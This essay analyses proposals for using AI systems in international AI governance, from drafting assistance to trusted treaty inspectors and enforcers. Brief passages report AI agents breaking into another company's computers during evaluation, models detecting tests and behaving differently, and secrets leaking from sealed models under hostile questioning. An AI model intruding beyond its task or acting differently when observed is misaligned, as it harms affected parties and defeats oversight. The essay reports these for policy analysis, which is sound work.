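# Human-AI co-governance: using AI systems in international AI governance while humans keep the decisions

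## Who governs AI internationally, and what work that involves

International AI governance is the set of rules, standards, assessments and bodies through which states jointly deal with artificial intelligence. Governments share information, ask experts for assessments and occasionally sign agreements in several forums, most of them only a few years old. There is no world regulator for AI. Human-AI co-governance, a term from a January 2026 essay by Jia Zifang and Wang Dong in the newspaper China Daily, is a proposal to give AI systems part of this governance work while humans still set the objectives and boundaries, coordinate between states and make the final decisions.

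In most international bodies, member states make the decisions, experts advise, and a secretariat of permanent staff gathers submissions, writes papers and circulates drafts. On the UN's climate panel, for example, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists weigh the evidence and write the reports. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this arrangement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. It keeps governments involved in the science, but it is slow, since one round of climate assessment takes six or seven years.

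### The main bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to do something similar for AI at a faster pace. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The members review existing research, report once a year and publish shorter thematic briefs in between. In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel described its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The co-chairs recommended no policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments also wanted the panel to be free of company influence, but its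 independence from companies is arguable. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations essay.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political forum that the panel informs. All 193 UN member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Dialogue does not make law, and its present mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion in which some participants found the Geneva talks abstract, while others valued them as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance.

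The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, works through shared data and non-binding standards, such as its 2019 AI Principles. It keeps a public database of events in which AI led to harm, and it hosts a scheme through which developers voluntarily report how they manage risk.

Technical testing has its own network. Ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. A year later they dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). In July 2026 the members completed their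 first joint guidance, including how to choose a test and how to make two laboratories' results comparable. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines the guidance.

China is not in that network and has been building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. A Council of members will take the decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. China's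 legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The spokesman was still describing preparations, so there is no record yet of how the organisation works in practice.

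Observers disagree about the purpose of the Shanghai organisation. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats the UN as the main channel of AI governance and the organisation as a platform for the Global South. Tanner and colleagues see in it an ambition to build an alternative structure. Its stated priorities, which include training, matching countries with technology suppliers and supporting the UN, are consistent with either view. At least so far, a country can join without choosing sides, since Kenya belongs to both the Shanghai organisation and the Western-led testing network.

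### Seven tasks

Governing AI across borders consists of seven tasks: noticing risks, warning about them, setting objectives, drafting, negotiating, deciding and checking compliance. Different people do them, and some tasks get far more attention than others.

The company that built an AI system is usually the first to notice a risk, because its staff see test results that nobody else sees. Government institutes also check for risks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, before release. Once systems are released, the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology record incidents in their databases. The weak point is what developers disclose. Some disclosures are compulsory, but the Independent International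 Scientific Panel on AI found that government experts mostly get the test data that developers choose to share.

A warning has to reach someone who can act on it in time. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns all governments at once. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, covered an incident in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents. Institutes also alert each other directly. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information on frontier risks and to explore joint testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

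Governments set the objectives of AI governance, and they are divided over what it should achieve. A six-month consultation before the Geneva session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. Better test data would not remove this difference, because it is about priorities.

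Who drafts the documents depends on the forum. The UN panel's experts write their own reports, and governments limited UN staff to administrative and logistical help. The testing network's member institutes produced its guidance. For a resolution or a treaty, diplomats and secretariat staff turn proposals into a draft that delegations can negotiate.

Arguing is a separate task, as the resolution that created the UN panel shows. Developing countries wanted governments to have some channel for guiding the panel and a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any such channel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, the negotiators could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague text that left open even how the panel would set its own rules of procedure. They disagreed about what they wanted rather than how to word it, and they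 could create a panel only by accepting a vague text.

States then decide by vote, by consensus, or by signing and ratifying a treaty. China's foreign minister signed the Shanghai agreement in July, and China's legislature approved it in November. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed that private firms settle many of the most important questions about AI, including what data to train on, which safeguards to build and when a model is fit for release.

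Verification, or checking compliance, is the least developed of the seven. AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and anyone checking whether a developer keeps its promises must mostly rely on what the developer reports. Some leading developers have set risk thresholds above which they restrict a model, but they define the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain's institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on goodwill. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The European Union has gone further by legally requiring reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but in 2026 it delayed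 its high-risk obligations by 16 months.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence before they impose costly rules, but AI develops so fast that solid evidence may come too late to use. The UN panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early risks regulating the wrong thing, while one that waits may act after the harm has happened or the technology has spread too far to recall.

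Part of the difficulty is how fast AI advances. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grows three- to eightfold in the year between annual reports. A climate-style cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow, so the panel reports yearly and publishes briefs in between. The drawback, according to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, is that the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, while the long cycles of the older panels leave time for extensive review of drafts.

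The evidence also has problems that greater speed would not fix. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests. Many tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. Some models may detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a reassuring result can mean either that the system is safe or that it detected the test.

The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to tests in realistic, changing environments, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and continued measurement after release. These should provide evidence sooner and make it more informative. How much evidence is enough depends on which mistake a government would rather make. When the report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait", as UN News' *'The science is here'* reported. The panel gave governments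 no such instruction, in keeping with its mandate.

### What AI systems can do with documents and data

Much of this work is reading, sorting, comparing and summarising, which large language models (AI systems trained on text) do well. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. By mid-2026 the best models answered around 95% of the questions on a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36% in 2023. They could also analyse large datasets and write working code, and the panel expected agents to soon complete programming jobs that take a person days or weeks. Newer models are more capable. The panel also reports that AI help in screening scientific literature, a task closer to a secretariat's work, may have cut the workload by about 60% in some research settings. Such systems could comfortably process 1,500 submissions.

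Their reliability is less consistent. The panel warned that language models produce fluent text more easily than accurate text, and that readers tend to take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. Performance also varies by language, which is a problem for bodies that serve the whole world. In November 2026 the panel found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, according to a summary in the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from the UN's innovation network (UNIN). A system that handles an English submission well may do worse with one in a language with little text online.

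### Authority, delegation and accountability

A party that can do a task should not necessarily have the final say on it. Decision authority is the recognised power to settle a question in a way that binds or guides others. Delegation is handing a task or decision to another party, with or without the power to take it back. Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

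Repairing a leaking roof on a block of flats can involve all of these. The owners' meeting has the authority to order a new roof. It can ask a property manager to collect quotes, which delegates a task but leaves the decision with the owners. It can also delegate some decisions by letting the manager order any repair below a certain sum without asking. The owners can withdraw that permission next year, unless they have signed a ten-year contract that they can't end early. If a bill looks wrong, the manager has to explain it to the meeting and may lose the job.

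Under human-AI co-governance, AI systems would gather information and perhaps draft agreements, while states kept the vote. The threat of dismissal can't hold an AI system accountable as it can a human manager, so some person or organisation has to answer for the system's work.

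## The case for AI assistance with humans deciding

Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University want AI to help govern AI because they think governments are too slow to manage alone. *Governing AI before it governs us* (Jia and Wang, 2026) lists risks that no country can keep out, including job losses, cheap autonomous drones, and disinformation that AI makes more persistent and harder to detect. Countries therefore have to cooperate, but geopolitical rivalry makes them distrust each other. Speed may be the more fundamental problem, since money and talent pour into AI development while policymaking and international coordination move far more slowly.

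Under human-AI co-governance, AI systems would help identify risks, issue early warnings and support the "preliminary design" of governance mechanisms. Humans would keep control of objectives, boundaries, final decisions and ethical oversight, and would remain "fully accountable" for all four. Humans would also handle coordination between countries, because Jia and Wang consider it political and "non-standardized". They don't explain "non-standardized", but presumably they mean that nobody can specify the right result in advance, as one can when checking that a form is complete.

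Jia and Wang would start with technical safety standards, which they call the lowest common denominator among states. National technology authorities, law-enforcement agencies and leading AI companies would work on the standards together, and the countries and companies at the frontier would help developing countries train people and build digital infrastructure. They cite civil aviation as a precedent, because countries with very different politics follow shared safety rules. This supports starting with safety standards, but it is not evidence for using AI in governance, since people built the aviation system without AI.

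Jia and Wang suggest two possible standards: a ban on AI systems independently making wartime decisions, and uniform labels for AI-generated images and video. The labels are a much better fit for a lowest common denominator, because autonomous weapons may give armed forces an advantage, so a ban is about power as well as safety. Five months earlier, Wang had written with Zhang Xueyu in *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* ("China's vision for global AI governance") that the world lacked effective mechanisms to constrain such weapons (Wang and Zhang, 2025). That essay also covered rivalry and the gap between rich and poor countries, but it included no role for AI systems in governance.

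Jia and Wang also hope that work on safety standards will build trust between China and the United States. In May 2026 the two heads of state agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The agreement makes this hope somewhat more realistic, although a dialogue is still far from a shared standard.

### What the proposal leaves open

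Jia and Wang describe the division of labour in four sentences, which is normal for a short opinion piece but leaves the main design questions unanswered. They don't say whether the AI would be a general-purpose language model or a system built for one job, such as monitoring incident reports. They also don't say who would run it. A UN secretariat, a national testing institute and an AI company would each have different access to data and different reasons to play down a warning.

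It is also unclear what counts as a final decision. Suppose an AI system reads a month of incident reports, flags 400 of them and ranks them by seriousness. An official sends the top five to governments, which decide what to do about each. Humans made every formal decision, but the ranking largely determined that no government would discuss the other 395. Jia and Wang's wording allows the ranking to count as either preparatory work or a decision.

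The remaining problem is liability. If report number six described the start of a serious accident, the official, the organisation that bought the system and the company that built it could each blame the others. The phrase "fully accountable" rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't specify which human must answer for the accident, or to whom.

### The argument step by step

The case for co-governance depends on seven premises. Jia and Wang state four of them fairly directly, and the other three have to be true for their conclusion to follow.

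1. AI risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. (Empirical, stated.)
2. International governance moves too slowly to keep up with AI. (Empirical, stated.)
3. Preparatory work, such as gathering evidence and writing first drafts, causes much of the delay. (Empirical, unstated.)
4. AI systems can do this work faster than people and well enough to be useful. (Empirical, unstated.)
5. Humans should choose the objectives and limits, make the binding decisions and answer for them. (Normative, stated.)
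6. People who receive advice from an AI system can still judge it for themselves. (Empirical, unstated.)
7. Rival states have enough of a common interest in technical safety to begin there. (Empirical, stated.)

It follows that states should use AI systems for the preparatory work, beginning with safety standards, and keep the decisions for people.

Many officials agree that governance is too slow. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026), Wang Jiangping, a former Chinese vice-minister of industry and information technology, called the speed of updating governance systems the most significant challenge in AI governance. But slowness alone doesn't justify using AI. A government could accept that AI risks cross borders, that diplomacy is slow and that rivals share an interest in safety, and conclude that the UN should hire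 more staff instead.

The specific case for AI therefore depends on the three unstated premises. If states are slow mainly because they disagree, faster drafting will save them little time. If officials tend to accept whatever the system recommends (automation bias), they will keep the decision in name only. Evidence can in principle settle these points.

The normative premise is different because no test result could refute it. Someone who thinks that people have a right to be governed by other people would keep it however good AI systems became, though someone who cares only about outcomes would drop it once those systems chose better rules than governments do.

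### Why the line is at decisions

Jia and Wang let AI systems take part in drafting but reserve the final decision for humans. The work could also be divided by task, for example by letting AI systems summarise documents but never draft them. Jia and Wang give little explanation for their choice beyond accountability, but there are at least three reasons for it.

The first reason is that mistakes in preparatory work do less harm than mistakes in final decisions. A delegate can catch a bad clause in a draft before the vote, but once the clause is in a treaty, it binds every party until they agree to change it. The strength of this reason depends on how well people check the drafts.

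Accountability is another reason for humans to make the decisions. Voters can remove a government that signed a bad agreement, but if a language model made the decision alone, the people affected would have no one to hold to account.

Lastly, a division of work based on tasks would keep changing as AI improves. If humans kept drafting only because language models drafted badly, a better model would remove that reason. Reserving decisions for humans doesn't depend on their being more competent. Flat owners keep the vote on a new roof even when their property manager knows more about roofs, because they have to pay for it and live under it.

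Coordination doesn't fit this pattern. An AI system could carry proposals between delegations without deciding anything, yet Jia and Wang keep this task for humans. One defence is that negotiation consists of many small decisions, such as which concession to offer first and which objection to ignore, but drafting also involves many small decisions, and they are willing to let AI help with that.

### Related proposals

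The phrase "governing AI with AI" appeared in Chinese research before Jia and Wang's essay. Ge Huilin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed a sample of 920 publications and listed it as one of four directions for future work, alongside data protection, transparent algorithms and shared values. They have in mind automated tools for checking compliance and "distributed" mechanisms for collaboration. They expect governance to move from "manual intervention" to "intelligent collaboration". This suggests a smaller role for humans than Jia and Wang want, but they don't say who would make the final decisions.

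Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, makes a similar complaint about slowness, but would use technology to help companies and other groups keep common rules, whereas Jia and Wang would use it to help states write them. *分布式 AI治理* (江, 2025), or "Distributed AI governance", argues that governments and summits keep repeating the same principles with few results because they rely on universal, centrally made law. In Jiang's view, regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the organisations involved, and have weaker incentives to act than companies have to innovate. Jiang would let groups with similar aims form their own compliance communities, using technical tools to guarantee that members can trust each other. Public authorities would still deal with AI conduct that causes serious safety or ethical problems.

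Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, comes closest to this view of the role of humans. His 2025 essay "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" describes a scheme in which competing AI systems answer a large number of questions and a human jury answers a small sample of them. The AI systems whose answers best match the jury's then supply the answers to the rest. This lets a few people guide far more decisions than they could examine themselves.

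In a later post, Buterin argued that decentralised autonomous organisations (groups whose members vote online on shared rules and funds) have the same main weakness as democracies, a shortage of attention, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. AI could help people use their attention better, but he called "AI becomes the government" dystopian, because weak AI would govern badly and strong AI would be catastrophic. His reason for keeping humans in charge therefore gets stronger as AI improves, while Jia and Wang's appeal to accountability applies equally at every level of capability.

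Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt would give AI more to do than the others would. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they look for AI applications that could reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Some applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, would help people understand what is coming. Others would address particular dangers, for instance by detecting outbreaks early or automating AI safety research.

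Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt differ from Jia and Wang on the third group, tools for coordination. Negotiations can fail because there are too many parties, too little time or secrets that nobody wants to reveal. An AI system could compare many possible agreements and process each side's confidential information without passing it on. It could also serve as an arms inspector that both sides trusted not to leak its findings. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust systems could enforce some treaty provisions, which goes well beyond assistance.

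They acknowledge that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power. Tools that make commitments credible could also make threats credible, or lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them. These are good reasons to be more cautious about using AI for coordination than for literature searches, even if one doesn't accept Jia and Wang's claim that coordination is inherently a human job.

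The Forethought essay also argues that the order in which AI tools and capabilities arrive matters. AI companies will build many useful tools eventually, but a monitoring system is worth much more if it arrives a few months before a dangerous capability than a few months after. One country or company can speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require agreement among many. That is a practical advantage for anyone who, like Jia and Wang, worries about slow diplomacy.

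### Locating the proposal on three scales

"Humans decide and AI assists" can describe very different arrangements. Zeynep Engin, a researcher at University College London, developed a framework for telling them apart. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, replaces labels such as "human in the loop" with three scales:

- **Decision authority** is about who decides. In medical diagnosis a doctor usually has the last word, while in automated trading the system may have almost complete authority.
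- **Process autonomy** is the degree to which the system can work without human intervention.
- **Accountability configuration** is about who answers for the outcome, and how developers, operators and institutions share that responsibility.

A system can be high on one scale and low on another. Many banks let AI systems search for fraud with little supervision but tightly restrict what the systems may decide. Engin calls such uneven combinations "governance asymmetries" and considers them normal. Systems can also move in either direction along a scale. Several social media platforms gave AI a dominant role in content moderation, then brought back stronger human oversight after wrongful removals damaged trust.

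Jia and Wang's proposal leaves most decision authority with humans, although its three AI tasks would not all influence decisions equally. Identifying a risk gives officials information. Drafting a preliminary design is closer to making a recommendation, because any draft favours some options over others. Engin identifies a threshold between systems that inform decisions and systems that make them, and Jia and Wang would keep AI on the informing side.

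Process autonomy is harder to place because they don't discuss it. Early warning probably requires a lot of it, since a system that reads thousands of reports a day is of little use if someone has to approve every step. Such a system would probably cross the second threshold Engin describes within its first week. At that threshold, people check samples instead of verifying each output, as a tax office does when it has too many automated assessments to review.

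Humans are accountable, at least formally. Engin would also ask how that accountability is divided among the people and organisations involved, which Jia and Wang do not address. The system would therefore probably work largely unsupervised and have no formal power to decide, and it would not be specified who answers for it.

Engin also distinguishes decision authority from epistemic authority, the capacity to produce claims that others find credible, and expects epistemic authority to lead to decision authority. An assistant whose warnings usually turn out to be right may gain influence that nobody voted to give it.

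These placements are rough judgements. Engin hasn't tested the framework against deployments over time and leaves its application to international bodies to future work. The three scales also have no validated measures.

### Example: a shared label for AI-generated video

Jia and Wang mention labels for AI-generated video but don't work out how co-governance would produce them. China issued its own labeling rules in 2025, which Ge and colleagues describe as a response to false information. Suppose 30 countries want a common rule and divide the seven tasks of governance as Jia and Wang propose.

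The first task is to notice the problem. AI systems search news reports and complaints to video platforms in dozens of languages and group similar cases. One group consists of fake videos in which finance ministers recommend an investment scheme. Human analysts examine a sample to establish whether the videos are AI-generated and whether anyone lost money.

The system then detects that such cases have risen from 20 to 300 in a month and drafts an alert. An official decides whether to send it, and to whom. That decision takes some judgement, because a public alert just before an election might also encourage politicians to dismiss genuine footage as fake.

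Governments next set the objective. An AI system can summarise what companies, journalists and the public have asked for, and estimate how many videos each option would cover. But ministers have to choose the aim, which affects what needs a label. Labelling realistic videos of real people may be enough to prevent fraud, but if the aim is for viewers always to know when they are watching AI-generated material, cartoons need labels too.

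AI can help most with drafting. It compares the existing national rules, lists where their definitions conflict and writes several versions of a common text. One version requires a visible mark on the screen, another a hidden signal in the file, and a third both. The human drafters then look for policy choices hidden in the wording. For example, the phrase "substantially generated" by AI affects whether the rule covers a video of a real interview in which AI cleaned up the sound. A system might adopt that phrase simply because most national laws use it, and the drafters need to notice that using it would decide a question their governments haven't discussed.

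Diplomats negotiate and decide what to trade, while AI systems translate, track amendments and calculate what each would cost. One country wants three extra years because its broadcasters can't afford new equipment. Another fears that hidden signals would help police trace the makers of political satire. Under Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's approach, each delegation could instead tell an AI system in confidence what it would accept, and the system would search for a text within everyone's limits.

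Ministers then adopt the agreement and national parliaments ratify it. AI has no formal role at this stage, although many of those voting will probably have read a briefing it helped write.

AI can help again with checking compliance, because nobody can watch every video online. Suppose a detection tool examines a million unlabelled videos, of which 20,000 are AI-generated and should have had a label. The tool catches 90% of these, or 18,000, but also wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 genuine videos, or 9,800. More than a third of its 27,800 flags are therefore false. Human inspectors would have to confirm a case before accusing a platform of breaking the rule. They probably could not watch all 27,800 videos, so they would need to decide which ones to check and how many errors to accept in the rest.

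## The case for delegating more than assistance

Jia and Wang reserve final decisions for humans because humans can be held accountable for them. Supporters of wider delegation start from cases where human discretion is the problem. A human inspector who reads a rival's secret files will remember what they contain. A government that signs a treaty may break it once that becomes profitable, and an official who awards contracts may take a bribe. If an AI system could do these jobs without retaining secrets, breaking commitments or taking bribes, giving a human the final decision would bring these problems back.

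### An inspector that both sides trust

Suppose two rival states have promised not to train AI models above a certain size. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but the records that would prove it would also reveal how the other builds its models. A cryptographic technique called secure multi-party computation partly solves this problem. It lets several parties work out a joint result, such as which of two people is richer, without showing each other their figures. But it needs an exact specification of the calculation, and nobody can write one for deciding whether engineering records reveal an undeclared training run.

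Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a capable AI model as the trusted go-between. For a treaty, the procedure might look like this:

1. The two states agree on a model, the exact question, the files the model may read and the answers it may give, for example only YES or NO.
2. They load the model onto isolated hardware and confirm that it is the version they agreed on.
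3. The inspected state sends its records in encrypted form, and only the isolated hardware can decrypt them.
4. The model reads the records and produces an answer, and a separate filter blocks anything other than YES or NO.
5. Both states receive the answer, and the hardware erases everything else.

Shumailov and colleagues give a smaller example. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores users' private data safely, and the company doesn't want to reveal business secrets. The two sides agree on a model and a question, the model examines the code and the database, and both get a notice if it finds a problem.

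Governments would still choose how to respond to a violation, but they would leave it to the AI inspector to determine whether one had occurred. They couldn't check its finding against the evidence, because the inspection is designed to keep that evidence from the other side. This makes the inspector more than an assistant. When an AI assistant summarizes 1,500 public submissions, an official who doubts the summary can read the submissions.

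For the scheme to work, the model must keep no memory of what it reads, and information must flow only along fixed routes that both parties can verify. The model must also be good enough at the task and be vetted for hidden flaws. Shumailov and colleagues considered all of these conditions only partly achievable in 2025. A separate difficulty is who could build a model that both Washington and Beijing would accept.

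Some of the hardware exists. Chip makers sell processors with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also sign a digital fingerprint of the model inside, so both states can confirm which model is running. But Shumailov and colleagues found that the AI chips of the time, such as Nvidia's H100, did not fully protect data in memory or guarantee that it was erased afterwards. Operators would therefore have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between inspections.

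A working prototype followed in September 2026. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how it ran three small language models on an Intel processor and an H100 GPU. In one test, a model answered questions about a private document without revealing certain names in it. In another, a model worked out what several private lists had in common.

Without further protection, models sealed inside secure hardware still revealed secret material in about half to all of their outputs under hostile questioning. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked secrets. Leakage fell to 5% of outputs or less. The check took about 9 seconds, plus another 29 if an answer needed rewriting. By comparison, cryptographic methods can take around five minutes to produce one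 fragment of a word with a model of similar size.

Five per cent is low for a prototype but high for a system that guards military secrets. If each hostile question had an independent 5% chance of extracting something, 20 questions would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Restricting the model to YES or NO is much safer, although 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can still single out one possibility among a million. The states would therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

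Accuracy is another problem, since the protected models scored only 0.64 to 0.69 at comparing lists, where 1 is a perfect match. Today's frontier models are far more capable than the small ones in this test, so I expect accuracy to be a smaller obstacle than security.

Security is harder because the parties must trust the chip manufacturers, and Duddu and He left most attacks on the hardware itself out of scope. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the treaty case, where the attacker is a well-resourced state, and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough. They still see promise in a jointly built "evaluations bot", which could run experiments on a rival's model with more access than any state would give foreign staff. In November 2024 they rated AI review of secret data as moderately feasible within one to four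 years.

An inspected state could also cheat by supplying false or incomplete records, because the chip's signature proves only which records the model read. For example, the state could hand over accurate records from one data centre while training a forbidden model in another.

Scher and Thiergart would address part of this by comparing the fingerprint of the model under inspection with that of the model in use, and by re-running parts of its training. Finding hidden data centres takes other methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways of detecting violations, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, whistleblowers and on-site inspections. AI could help analyse the satellite images, but most of this work would not depend on a trusted model. Every method for monitoring a country from outside has a known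 weakness. For example, a state could put a data centre underground and release its heat into a lake.

An AI inspector would therefore be one part of a verification system that relied heavily on people. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in under a year, and that physical access can often replace missing technology. The AI inspector is most useful for material so sensitive that a state would never show it to a foreigner.

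### An enforcer that cannot back out

Detecting a violation doesn't prevent it, so states might want an enforcer as well. For example, suppose states A and B each choose whether to obey a limit on AI training or secretly exceed it. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B complies | B cheats |
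|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Cheating is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied. Promises don't help when neither side can verify them, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

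Now add an enforcer that catches and punishes a cheating state with probability *p*, at a cost to that state of *F*. The expected penalty is *pF*. Cheating then yields 4 − *pF* against a state that complies and 1 − *pF* against one that cheats, so complying is better in both cases if *pF* is greater than 1. With a 50% chance of punishment and a cost of 4, the expected penalty is 2, and the table changes:

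| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Both states now do better by complying, whatever the other does.

Governments may detect a violation and do nothing, because punishing a rival can disrupt trade or even risk a war. If they punished only one detected violation in five, the expected penalty would fall from 2 to 0.4, and cheating on a compliant rival would again be worth more than complying (3.6 against 3). An AI enforcer could in principle punish every violation it detected.

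*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) provides the most ambitious basis for delegating more than assistance to AI. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly. AGI-based institutions could then competently pursue those goals for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". If the goals were the terms of a treaty, each state could rely on the institution to enforce them long after the governments that signed the treaty had gone. Human institutions are less predictable because officials retire and their successors may interpret the same clause differently.

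Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about what AGI would make feasible and is not a recommendation. Credible commitments have wide uses, however. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers them a key factor in bargaining, from trade to international conflict, and examines how advanced AI systems might make them and the practical problems involved.

Less ambitious enforcement devices could come sooner. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that would be attached to AI chips and could control which other chips each one connects to. If nearly all AI chips had these controls, an international authority could also restrict the chips to running approved models. Scher and Thiergart consider this moderately feasible within two to six years, though defining which chips to cover would be difficult. The processors would enforce a fixed rule without interpreting a treaty.

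Another option is to train AI models to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this could work for current models after a few years of research, but their overall estimate is "1–100? years" because controlling the behaviour of much more advanced systems may be extremely difficult. The same problem would apply to controlling an AI enforcer capable of interpreting a treaty.

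An enforcer that always acts also needs to judge violations correctly. If a compliant state has a probability *q* of wrongly receiving a penalty *F*, its expected payoff is 3 − *qF* when the other side also complies. A 10% error rate reduces the treaty's value to that state by only 0.4 if the penalty is 4, but by 4 if the penalty is 40, which leaves the state worse off than if both sides cheated without a treaty.

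The payoff table also assumes that each state most wants to cheat while the other complies. A government that thought an unrestricted AI race might destroy its own country could value that outcome at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to comply as long as its rival did, and a reliable inspector could give it enough confidence in the rival's compliance without an enforcer. States that are worried enough about AI may therefore need better verification more than automatic punishment.

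#### When the treaty is wrong

The most serious objection is that a commitment nobody can revoke also makes its mistakes permanent. Suppose the treaty limits the computing power that states may use to train a model. Scher and Thiergart use such a limit as a proxy for risk, but warn that governments may later need to focus on what happens after initial training or when people run the model. More efficient training methods could also make dangerous systems possible below the limit.

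An AI enforcer that kept applying the original limit would then block some harmless projects while allowing dangerous ones. Both governments might recognise the mistake and be unable to correct it. Finnveden and colleagues' argument applies to many different goals, so an institution that could preserve a good treaty for millions of years could also preserve a bad one.

Supporters can reply that a commitment can be useful without being permanent. The treaty could prevent either state from leaving on its own while allowing both to amend it together. This would preserve most of the benefit, because in the payoff table each state is tempted to cheat while the other complies. The treaty could also expire after ten years unless both states renewed it.

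Each solution has a drawback. A state that benefits from a mistake can veto the amendment that would correct it. An expiry date gives both sides a reason to prepare secretly for the day the limits end. The enforcer would also need a reliable way to tell a genuine joint decision from a forged or coerced one.

I think joint amendment is still the best of these options. The payoff argument only supports an enforcer that no single state can switch off. The risk of a permanent mistake is a strong reason to let the states switch it off together.

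### AI as part of a government

George Papandreou, a former prime minister of Greece, has proposed a "fourth branch of government", according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Citizens would discuss laws and policies with support from AI and try to reach a consensus. Papandreou is concerned that social media platforms give people a false sense of power. The report mentions no decisions that the AI would make, so the proposal is much closer to assistance than the phrase "fourth branch" suggests.

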